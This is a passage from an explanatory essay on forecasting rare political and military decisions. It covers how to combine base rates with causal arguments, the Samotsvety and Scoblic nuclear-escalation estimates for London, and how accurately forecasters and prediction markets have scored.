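Because the two averages require no further judgement, they are convenient but ignore how reliable each number is. They treat six attacks in 200 disputes the same as one attack in 33, because both give a rate of about 3%. But the first count is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 6%, and the second with anything from 0.1% to 16%.

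A forecaster can combine the count with the causal argument by treating the argument as a chosen number of extra cases. For example, the analyst's 30% estimate could be treated as 20 imaginary disputes, 6 of which led to attacks. Adding these to the 200 real disputes, which included 6 attacks, gives 12 in 220, or 5.5%. Adding them instead to the smaller set of 33 disputes, which included 1 attack, gives 7 in 53, or 13%.

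The analyst's record helps to set that number. If events the analyst put at about 30% have happened 12% of the time, the forecaster should treat the new 30% as roughly 12%. If no record is available for the analyst, the forecaster can use the record of similar arguments as a rough substitute. For example, the cost argument was right about Ukraine in seven years out of eight.

In most of the 200 disputes, an attack would have done the leader serious harm, which is probably why only 3% of the leaders attacked. A forecaster who starts from 3% and lowers it because war would ruin the president is counting that harm twice. The argument should lower the estimate only if war would hurt him more than it would have hurt the other leaders.

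The analyst's 30% can have the same problem. If the analyst started from the 3% count and adjusted upward, averaging the two numbers uses the count twice. If the analyst ignored the count and started from an even chance, the argument lowered the estimate from 50% to 30%. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.43, and applying it to the 3% count gives 1.3%.

That result lies outside the range from 3% to 30%, as it should when two sources have separate evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start from 50%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Together, their evidence justifies 10%. If both had started from 10% and found independent evidence that raised their estimates to 25%, the combined evidence would justify 50%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review methods of this kind, which multiply probabilities,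 alongside the two averages. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend one called upco, which gives the same answer regardless of the order in which opinions arrive, whereas taking the midpoint with each new opinion in turn gives the most weight to the last one.

Few analysts could say what probability they started from, so it is better to ask them how much the argument should change the odds than to ask for a probability. For the president, weighting the explanations seems the best method, because the forecaster has to consider how the 3% splits between leaders in danger and the rest. When nobody can divide the count that way, the next best method is to adjust it by a modest likelihood ratio. Averaging the two probabilities makes sense mainly when one is right, the other is worthless, and the forecaster can't tell which is which.

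### Bayesian networks in a forecasting tournament

In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) tested whether these networks could improve on a crowd's forecast. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament funded by the US government in the early 2010s. The data included 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

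Martin first computed a consensus for the moment of each forecast, using the most recent 72% of forecasts on the question and giving more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often. A formula then pushed the consensus away from 50%, so that 10% became 3.6%. The networks and the logistic regressions predicted the outcome from up to four inputs: the forecast, its distance from the consensus, the number of days left, and the forecaster's past accuracy. Martin tested each model on questions left out of its training data.

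The consensus alone did best, with an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.94 for the networks and 0.84 for the logistic regressions. Networks that allowed for links among the four facts did no better than networks that treated them as independent. Adding the days left and the forecaster's record to the other two facts didn't help. Martin suggests that the consensus already contained most of this information, and that the networks lost some of the rest by sorting each fact into a few categories. Cutting the forecasts from 120 levels to 10, for instance, removed about 40% of the information they carried about the other variables.

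The result is a good reason not to add a network to a well-weighted crowd forecast. It is weak evidence about the network for the president, because Martin's networks combined people's answers and did not model anyone's decision. The 0.985 also includes forecasts made as late as the day before a question closed, when many outcomes were probably obvious.

### How far to defer to the count

Some forecasters think the count should nearly always dominate. Kokotajlo (2019) sets out the case for this in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The project taught some of its forecasters a list of principles and asked them to note which ones they used. Comparing a question with a class of similar cases was the only principle significantly associated with better accuracy. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting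 it with the inside view. In his earlier tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, simple trend extrapolations beat all the human experts.

Kokotajlo questions the first finding because questions with a good reference class may simply be easier. A superforecaster also told Kokotajlo that the organisers picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, a range that excludes an attack with a base rate of 3%.

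The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued against extending the outside view to unusual events. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange with the economist Robin Hanson about when AI would arrive, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that the outside view needs past cases that are close to repeated draws from one process. He argued that anything looser is an analogy, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such condition.

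Yudkowsky later called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis", because each side insists that its own class is the right one. In the guide *inside outside view*, they end with "I'm taking my reference class and going home!" Maduro's capture could have produced such an argument, with one side using the 0.9% rate for an average Latin American country and the other using the 12% rate for a ruler under US indictment. Choosing between them requires a causal argument about why a president would order a raid. A forecaster who claims to rely only on the count has usually made that argument without stating it.

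In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise forecasters facing rival classes to pick several and compare their statistics. If the statistics agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. Kokotajlo found that superforecasters often combine several classes this way. The tournament is also a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because its forecasters had to choose among rival classes, and those who used reference classes still did better.

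Kokotajlo argued for the outside view in 2019 but recommended giving up the term two years later. As Beck reports, he objected that forecasters now apply it to unlike methods, from extending a trend to trusting a hunch about how common something is, which gives them all the good reputation of reference classes. His own 2019 argument is open to this objection, because the trends that beat Tetlock's experts were not counts of similar cases. Defenders of the term answer that all these methods avoid a detailed causal model, and that most commentators use them too little.

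Kokotajlo is right that forecasters should name their method. Forecasters who write "six of 200 leaders attacked" instead of "the outside view says 3%" give other people something to check. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when the reference classes are tiny and give different rates, as they did for Maduro. In the case of the president and the island, forecasters have 200 disputes to draw on, so they should give the count most of the weight.

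### Never below 5%?

One of the Samotsvety forecasters quoted a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site: "if a decision depends on one person, don't go below 5%". The stated reason was that outsiders can't see that person's constraints or most of their incentives. Three of the group's seven forecasts for nuclear use within a month were still below 5%.

The rule doesn't specify a period, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. A 5% chance every month adds up to 46% over a year. If 50 leaders could each order an attack on a neighbour, 5% a month would mean an average of 30 attacks a year. In Clauset's data, a new war between states began about every two years. That count leaves out small attacks, but they could hardly make up the difference. If the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed countries each had a 5% chance of ordering a nuclear attack every month,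 the chance of at least one attack within a year would be 99.6%. Even if only one leader had a 5% chance each year, there would be only a 1.6% chance of going 81 years without a nuclear attack, as the world has since Nagasaki.

Defenders could reply that the rule is meant only for a leader who is seriously considering the act. It may then be reasonable for the first month, but less so for later months. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a leader is determined to attack. A determined leader has a 50% chance of attacking in any given month, and any other leader never attacks. The chance of an attack in the first month is then 5%. If that month passes without an attack, the chance for the second month falls to 2.6%, because the leader is now less likely to be determined to attack. A forecaster who goes back to 5% each month ignores this evidence.

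The rule worsens a forecaster's score only slightly. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who always says 5% gets an average Brier score of 0.0115, compared with 0.0099 for one who says 1%. The difference is larger under the logarithmic score, where the average penalty is 0.081 instead of 0.056. But saying 1% when the true chance is 5% is a worse error on that measure. It adds 0.041 to the best possible penalty, while saying 5% when the true chance is 1% adds 0.025. A forecaster who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 5% therefore has some reason to favor the higher number.

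The greater harm is to whoever uses the forecasts. A government watching 50 leaders needs to know which of them have a 0.1% chance of taking the step and which have a 4% chance, but the rule gives all 50 the same probability.

The concern behind the rule is sound, and a forecaster can address it directly by weighting the explanations. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 1% if they understand the leader and 30% if they have misread him. A 5% floor then implies a 14% chance that they have misread him. That may be about right for a secretive ruler in the middle of a war, but far too high for a prime minister who needs the cabinet's consent.

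## If the leader acts, how likely is each consequence?

A government often needs to know both how likely a leader's decision is and what would follow from it. In October 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, people in London also wanted to know how likely the war was to reach them.

An *escalation chain* breaks such a question into steps and multiplies their probabilities:

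P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here A is Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, B is nuclear use beyond Ukraine, and C is a strike on London. The second factor is the chance of B once Russia has used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, which may be far higher than the chance of B today.

Base rates help less with the later steps. For A, a forecaster has the decades without nuclear use since 1945. There is no record for B and C, because nobody has ever used a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed country or its ally, so estimates of them rest almost entirely on arguments about how leaders would behave.

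### A chain that ends in London

Seven forecasters from Samotsvety estimated each step in October 2022, once for a month and once for a year.

| Step | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine, given use there | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London, given that spread | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

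The time window restarts at each step, so the first column covers up to three months and the second up to three years. Every factor is higher with the longer window, and the final yearly figure is 19 times the monthly one.

For the later steps, the forecasters reasoned mostly about motives. Some thought NATO would not respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear strike on a Ukrainian military target, and that leaders would hesitate to attack large cities because they live in them. Others thought miscalculation would become much more likely once a leader had broken the taboo on nuclear use.

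The group combined the answers for the later steps as it had for first use, by dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the log-odds of the other five. For spread within a month, it dropped 30% and 0.001%, and the remaining answers, from 0.13% to 15%, combined to 2.5%. Answers for London within a month ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%, wider than the 0.1% to 27% for first use.

Combining the answers step by step hides how far apart the forecasters were. Multiplying each forecaster's three monthly answers gives chances of a strike on London that range from 1 in 2 billion to 1.6%. Multiplying first and then combining the seven results in the same way would have given 0.012% instead of the published 0.019%. The plain average of the seven results is 0.27%, about 14 times the published figure, and one forecaster accounts for 87% of it.

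The group also estimated directly the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October, and their combined estimate was 0.066%. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the forecast, had expected this figure to be lower than the chain's because it covered only one month. He considered a threefold gap fairly normal for such small probabilities and trusted the chain's estimate more.

A reader who commented on the post compared each forecaster's direct answer with the result of multiplying that person's probabilities for the separate steps. Four of the seven direct answers were at least 8 times as high, which the reader found implausible. The largest gap, a factor of 48, arose because the steps covered only strikes on London that followed Russian use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Those steps gave 0.0026%, but the same forecaster saw a 0.125% chance of a strike on London if Russia did not use a nuclear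 weapon in Ukraine. Together these match the direct answer of 0.125%. The route left out was probably an accidental launch after a false alarm, which one member of the group named as the main risk.

Other routes also explain a second gap. The last two forecasters gave direct answers about 5 and 9 times as high as their other answers implied, so they do seem inconsistent.

### An expert's objections

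Samotsvety (2022) had published a similar chain in March, two weeks after the invasion, to estimate the chance that a well-informed Londoner would die in a nuclear attack within a month. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, thought the estimate was far too low and gave his own number for each step in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022).

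| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 times |
| A nuclear weapon hits London, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 times |
| An informed person fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 times |
| Someone still in London dies | 78% | 78% | – |
| All steps | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 times |

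Scoblic reached the first figure by adding a conventional war between Russia and NATO as an intermediate step. He put the chance of such a war within a year at 5%, and the chance of it turning nuclear at 25%. Multiplying gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month if the risk is constant. He thought conventional fighting would come first in 95% of nuclear exchanges, so the calculation leaves out few of them.

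The extra step is an improvement because the first estimate can draw on some history. Russian and NATO forces have come close to fighting many times and have almost always avoided it. In 2018, for example, American troops fought Russian mercenaries in Syria and the battle did not spread. From such cases Scoblic judged the chance of war to be under 10% and used the midpoint of that range. He had no similar cases for the 25%, which he got by combining his own judgement with the widely varying guesses of nuclear experts he had consulted.

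The two sides also disagreed about the rate before the invasion. In 2019 the researcher Luisa Rodríguez had averaged estimates by experts and forecasters and put the chance of a US-Russian nuclear exchange at 0.38% a year. Samotsvety thought this was too high for the period after the Cold War, citing new ways of defusing a crisis, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Scoblic pointed out that the hotline dates from 1963. He would have raised the rate to 0.65%, because most of the arms control treaties between the two countries had collapsed. Samotsvety replied that Rodríguez's figure was a plain average, and that the geometric mean of the odds was only 0.13%. Scoblic agreed that this should lower his estimate a little.

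Disagreement about how often nuclear war starts accounts for only a factor of 1.6 in the fifteenfold gap. Most of the gap comes from the later steps, for which nobody has a base rate.

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Scoblic had assumed that Londoners would try to leave only after nuclear fighting began in Europe, when the roads would be jammed. Samotsvety had in mind readers who would leave at an earlier warning. Scoblic accepted that such people would have a better chance, though he doubted that many would leave and stay away for months. If he used Samotsvety's 25% for this step, his total would fall to 0.013%, still over five times theirs.

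### Can leaders stop a nuclear war once it starts?

The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether leaders can control escalation. An 18% chance of a strike on London means that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would probably spare the city. Samotsvety argued that leaders would have chances to stop at each stage, and that Russia would hesitate to attack a country with its own nuclear weapons.

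Scoblic replied that London contains the political and military headquarters that Russian doctrine lists as targets. Leaders would have minutes to decide, and each side would have reason to fire its missiles before the other could destroy them. He also cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that his command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. The exercise is weak evidence of how real leaders would act, because it may be designed to test every stage of a war.

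Scoblic thought even odds would be reasonable given so little evidence, then raised his estimate to 65%. Samotsvety answered that there were four possible outcomes: an isolated accident, a war confined to Ukraine, a war confined to Europe, and a wider war. Someone with no evidence would then give each a 25% chance. Scoblic pointed out that dividing "confined to Ukraine" into several smaller outcomes would lower the chance of a wider war still further. He is right that we can't get the probability from ignorance alone, because the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities, just as Laplace's rule gives different answers for years and decades.

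A better forecast accounts for the disagreement over whether leaders can control escalation. Suppose the chance of a strike on London is 10% if they can and 80% if they can't. A forecaster who finds the two views equally convincing should say 45%. To reach Samotsvety's 18%, the forecaster would have to be 89% sure that escalation is controllable, which is more confidence than the evidence supports.

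Specialists also disagree. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), Kwong, Bartoux and Acton ran three workshops in which 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters estimated how invented crises in 2029 might escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could escalate to 100 more deaths, an adversary's nuclear alert, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use and finally a strike on a US state. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach the United States. This result seems closer to Samotsvety's view, but nuclear use in the study included a test explosion over the open sea, and restraint is much easier to imagine after a test than after an attack on NATO.

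### Other estimates of nuclear war

In March 2022, Metaculus (2022) asked 13 of its most accurate forecasters how likely the United States and Russia were to fight a full-scale nuclear war by the end of the year, with each side launching at least 100 warheads. Their median estimate was 0.35%. One forecaster described a four-step path: a clash that caused more than 100 NATO casualties, a NATO country's call for collective defence, a Russian nuclear strike on NATO territory, and full-scale war. The panel put the probability of that whole path well below 0.25% and thought an accident or false alarm was a more likely cause of war.

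The panel counted at least two serious false alarms in 50 years, one in the Soviet Union in 1983 and one over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. That gives a base rate of 4% a year for false alarms, but the count doesn't give a base rate for launching in response. If a leader would launch in response to 5% of such alarms, the risk of such a launch is 0.2% a year, and if the leader would launch in response to 1%, it is 0.04%.

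On October 17, UnHerd (2022) published a median forecast from the Swift Centre, another forecasting group, of a 9% chance of a hostile nuclear explosion in Europe by April 30, 2023. Within weeks the group had lowered this to 4%, because Russia seemed committed to fighting with conventional weapons. Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* then estimated that, within 90 days of such an explosion, there would be an 11% chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia and a 5% chance of a nuclear war between the two countries that killed at least a million people. Multiplying 4% by 5% gives a 0.2% chance that an explosion would occur by April 30 and be followed by such a war within 90 days.

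The 11% is already higher than Samotsvety's 9.6% for any nuclear spread within a year. The two groups disagreed even though they shared about two forecasters and so were not fully independent.

Larger surveys have asked about longer periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and nuclear experts gave 1%. For the institute's later survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The paper also lists earlier surveys, including one from 2005 in which 79 security specialists gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years.

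| Forecaster | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Scoblic, March 2022 | Russia-NATO nuclear exchange, at least one death | 1.25% |
| Samotsvety, March 2022 | The same | 0.8% |
| Metaculus panel, March 2022 | Full-scale US-Russian nuclear war | 0.45% |
| Rodríguez, 2019 | US-Russian nuclear exchange | 0.38% or 0.13% |
| Experts in Williams and colleagues, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
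| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 0.05% |

The table assumes constant risk within each period. The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, and one nuclear explosion is much more likely than 10 million deaths. But the last two rows cover the same event and still differ fivefold. Waiting until 2045 won't settle that disagreement, because both groups think a catastrophe by then is very unlikely.

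Even the lower annual rates add up, as Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* about a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. Over a century, that chance comes to 9.5%, and the experts' estimate of 0.25% a year comes to 22%.

### How long chains go wrong

A chain covers only the routes its author thought of. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. Multiplying 25% by 10% gives 2.5%, so half of the 5% total risk comes from scenarios in which China invades. A chain that began with Russia would miss most of that half. Multiplying medians from separate questions gives only an approximate figure, but the omission is clearly large.

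Routes can also skip steps. In the study by Kwong and colleagues, the crises could reach a strike on a US state by 16 paths. On average, participants' estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that such a strike would come by the path each thought most likely. But for every crisis, the participants between them chose at least five different paths as the most likely. They had to estimate the chance of each step to the next level but could leave out estimates for skipping levels, which may have made the step-by-step path look more probable than it is.

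Another mistake is to treat the steps as independent and use today's probability for an event that would follow a disaster. Swift Centre forecasters put the chance of a NATO country sending forces into Ukraine to fight at 0.6% in an ordinary 90-day period and 58% in the 90 days after a nuclear explosion. With a 4% chance of the explosion, the chance of both is 2.3%. Using the ordinary rate would give 0.024%, about a hundred times too low.

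The condition can also lower the chance of the next step. In the forecasts that UnHerd published, the risk of nuclear use in an average 30-day period was 1.3%. It would rise to 5.5% in the 30 days after Ukraine retook Chaplynka, near Crimea, but only to 1.6% after Ukraine retook Mariupol, far behind Russian lines. Most of the forecasters reasoned that if Russia was going to use a nuclear weapon, it would do so before losing Mariupol. If Russia lost the city without using one, it would already have shown some restraint.

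The same reasoning usually has the opposite effect once escalation has begun. Suppose one expert gives spread beyond Ukraine a 2% chance and London, given spread, a 5% chance, while another says 40% and 60%. Averaging each step gives 21% and 32.5%, for a product of 6.8%. But if the war did spread, Bayes' rule would raise the second expert's weight from 50% to 95%, and the chance for London from 32.5% to 57%. Multiplying 21% by 57% gives 12%, which is also the average of the two experts' own products. Samotsvety's forecasters did not fit this pattern, since the one who gave spread the highest chance, 30%, gave London the lowest.

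Splitting a forecast into more steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but each step adds another guess, and underestimates multiply. If each of three factors is half what it should be, the product is an eighth of the right answer. Kwong and colleagues note that five steps at 10% each give 1 in 100,000, while five steps at 1% give 1 in 10 billion. For one crisis over China, their participants' estimates of the probability of a strike on a US state differed by a factor of about 10²⁰.

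People also quote a conditional probability without its condition. In October 2022, Samotsvety misreported Scoblic's 5% as the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. His 5% was for conventional war within a year, and his figure for a nuclear exchange within a month was about 50 times lower.

A more famous estimate can also be mistaken for the overall risk. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Kwong and colleagues cite, US intelligence put the chance that Putin would order nuclear use at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Bunn gives the condition as a Ukrainian offensive that threatened Crimea. If encirclement had a 10% chance, this scenario would have added only 5 percentage points to the overall risk. Russia withdrew from the city in November 2022 before Ukraine could encircle its troops, so the forecast was never tested.

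### From a probability to a decision

A small probability can still justify a costly precaution. The usual rule is to take the precaution if

p × L > C

where p is the chance of the disaster, L is what it would cost, C is the price of the precaution, and the precaution removes the whole risk. The product p × L is the *expected loss*.

In March 2022 Samotsvety assumed that a Londoner had 50 years left to live, or 438,000 hours. Multiplying by a 0.0024% chance of death gives an expected loss of about 10 hours for staying another month. The group advised against leaving, because most people would lose more than that to missed work and the trouble of moving. Scoblic's 0.037% gives an expected loss of 162 hours. If someone would lose 60 hours by leaving for a month, Samotsvety's forecast favors staying and Scoblic's favors leaving.

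How forecasts are combined can matter just as much. The October chain covered up to three months, so leaving might have meant losing 180 hours. With the March figures for escape and death, the published 0.019% gives an expected loss of 16 hours from staying, while the plain average of the seven forecasters' chains, 0.27%, gives 227 hours. Someone who thinks each of the seven is equally likely to be right should use the plain average and would leave, but someone who thinks the highest forecaster was careless would stay.

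People can also use a chain to judge when waiting is safe. Samotsvety's monthly figures for the two remaining steps imply a 0.36% chance of a strike on London after nuclear use in Ukraine, 19 times the risk beforehand. The group therefore recommended leaving London if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. This advice is sensible if war spreads from Ukraine, but Londoners would get no such warning before a strike launched because of a false alarm.

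Scoblic objected to measuring nuclear war in lost hours at all. He noted that the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people but also transformed American politics and foreign policy, which a count of lost working time would miss. His objection concerns the value of L, and the rule still applies. A government that cares about the collapse of a country as well as the deaths should use a much larger L.

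The rule is harder to use when the precaution affects the other side's behaviour. Antony Blinken, the former US secretary of state, said in early 2025 that fear of nuclear use had contributed to American reluctance to give Ukraine long-range weapons. Kwong and colleagues quote him as saying that even a rise in the risk from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious. An increase of ten percentage points in nuclear risk is an enormous expected loss. But withholding the weapons harmed Ukraine, and it may have taught other leaders that nuclear threats work, which would raise the risk in later crises.

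Forecasters can disagree widely and still support the same decision. Williams and colleagues asked about a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought the network would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and that spending $500 million to promote it would raise its chance of being built from 15% to 25%. If the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people is 5%, the money would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' lower estimates imply 1,200 lives at about $420,000 each. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the network would be worth promoting on either forecast.

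## How accurate have people and markets been?

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 differed by a factor of five. One way to choose between them is to check how accurate their earlier forecasts were, but for rare events we would need a very long record to tell which group is more accurate.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose leaders take a certain step in 3% of disputes, and one forecaster always says 3% while another always says 1%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0291. The second's is 0.0295, which is worse by the square of the forecast error, (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004. That difference is far too small to notice in a short record.

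The logarithmic score shows how long it takes to tell them apart. When a leader acts, the first forecaster gave that outcome three times the probability that the second did. When he doesn't, the second forecaster did slightly better, with 99% against 97%. The first forecaster's average advantage per question is

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

The record favours the first forecaster by 20 to 1 once the total advantage reaches ln 20, or 3.0. At an average of 0.0132 a question, that takes about 230 questions. Even then, there is an 18% chance that fewer than five of the 230 leaders act, in which case the forecaster who said 1% does better on both scores.

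The questions also have to be independent, because several questions about Iran in the same month add little more information than one would. A group that asked about one unusual attack a week would need more than four years to reach 230 questions. Large errors show up much sooner. Six questions are usually enough to tell a forecaster who says 3% from one who always says 50%.

### What one surprise proves

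Suppose one forecaster gives an attack a 5% chance, another gives it 50%, and the leader attacks. Because the second forecaster gave the attack ten times the probability, the odds that the second has the better method should rise tenfold. But a reader who had thought the first forecaster nine times as likely to have the better method should now trust the two about equally.

Forecasters' full records are better evidence of their accuracy than a single forecast. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent attacks a 5% chance, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will happen. Suppose exactly one does, and another forecaster gave all 20 a 50% chance. That outcome is nearly 20,000 times more likely under the 5% forecasts than under the 50% forecasts, but someone who hears only about the one attack will conclude that the second forecaster was more accurate.

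### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that some people forecast politics better than others comes from four annual tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Mellers and colleagues report that five university teams competed to get the most accurate forecasts from a crowd. Their own team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events and won every year.

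The project assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate in all four years. It also put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. The superforecasters stayed accurate the following year, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had mostly been lucky. Updating forecasts often was the behaviour that best predicted accuracy.

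*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Chang, Chen and colleagues, found that less than an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6% to 11%, a large gain for so little training. The volunteers learned to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of the event, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Because they learned all of this at once, the improvement can't be attributed to reference classes alone.

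It is less clear how much of this carries over to rare military decisions. The questions covered pandemics, changes of leader, negotiations and economic shifts, and the organisers reportedly avoided events with probabilities close to zero. Even if 50 of the 500 questions had been about attacks with a 3% chance each, only one or two attacks would be expected. Superforecasters are probably better than most people at forecasting such attacks too, but the tournaments were too short to test this.

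Some of the project's results would be weaker evidence of skill if the events were rare. For example, its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time, which is impressive for uncertain questions. But if each attack has a 3% chance, someone who always says "no" will be right about 97% of the time.

The project moved the crowd's average further from 50% because each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence. This adjustment could do harm in forecasts of rare military decisions. At the strength Martin used, it turns 3% into 0.5%. A government that applied it to the risk of nuclear use would be relying on a correction fitted to very different questions.

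Precision also matters more for rare events. Superforecasters' forecasts became less accurate when the researchers rounded them to the nearest 10 percentage points. For a rare attack, that rounding would turn forecasts of both 1% and 4% into zero.

### Specialists and forecasts 25 years ahead

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether specialists do better when forecasting slow changes in their own field, using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes.

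The table gives average Brier scores over all the periods. The last row shows roughly what a forecaster would have scored by predicting the average rate for every case, although nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Forecaster | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Same average rate for every case | 0.08 | 0.13 |

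Specialists were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their probabilities were about as well calibrated as everyone else's, and nearly all of their advantage came from telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. The two groups were equally good at forecasting border changes, and both got worse faster over longer periods than they did on nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that building a bomb takes years of visible work on reactors and enrichment plants, while a border can move because one leader decides to send troops. If so, the border result is a better guide to how well people can forecast unusual attacks.

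The evidence is thin, however. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The successes they had to predict came from only three countries: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan's tests also followed India's. The forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and to put zero for anything closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero, and the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one.

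Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out. The ranking of the two groups therefore depended partly on whether one very unlikely event happened.

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions about events up to mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. There is therefore no strong reason to prefer either group's estimate of nuclear catastrophe.

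### Six forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The table gives scores for three forecasts by Sentinel's panel and three Polymarket prices from the past year, all about unusual American military steps.

| Date of forecast | Source | Question | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2025 | Sentinel | US attack on Venezuelan territory, January to March 2026 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
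| January 5, 2026 | Polymarket | US strike on Iran by January 31 | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| January 5, 2026 | Polymarket | US strike on Iran by June 30 | 35% | Yes | 0.42 |
| January 12, 2026 | Sentinel | US strike on Iran by March 31 | 59% | Yes | 0.17 |
| May 25, 2026 | Sentinel | US strike on Cuba by July 31 | 34% | Almost certainly not | 0.12 |
| October 29, 2026 | Polymarket | US strike on Iran before the November 3 midterms | 15.5% | Arguable | 0.71 or 0.02 |

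S&P Global's *Venezuelan President's Removal* (2026) reports air strikes on at least 10 targets in Venezuela on the day American forces seized Maduro, which clearly settles the Venezuelan question. The 34% for Cuba comes from Sentinel (2026), whose forecasters' estimates ranged from 20% to 50%. Steptoe's *US Intensifies Attrition Strategy Towards Cuba while Weighing Military Options* (2026) reports that the United States was still weighing its military options on July 27, four days before the deadline.

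The last row is harder to score. *Iran Truce Odds Dip to 84.5% Before US Vote* (Santos, 2026) reported that traders had put the chance of no strike on Iran before the midterms at 84.5%, which implies 15.5% for a strike. By the morning of election day, American forces had struck Iran's Qeshm Island, which in ordinary language is a strike on Iran before the vote. Yet *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall 20 Points to 78%* (Petrov, 2026) found that traders still gave a 78% chance that the ceasefire had held through November 2. The traders seem to have doubted either that the strikes came soon enough or that they counted under the contract.

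The table's average Brier score depends heavily on whether the strikes count. If they do, it is 0.27, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. If they don't, it is 0.15, which is much better. Both scores are consistent with good forecasting. If all six probabilities had been exactly right and the questions independent, the expected average would have been 0.20, and luck would typically have moved the actual average about 0.07 in either direction.

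Three of the six questions overlap because they concern the same American decision to attack Iran in February. The average forecast was 51% for the three questions where a clear attack occurred and 26% for the two where none did. The difference is in the right direction, but it could easily be chance.

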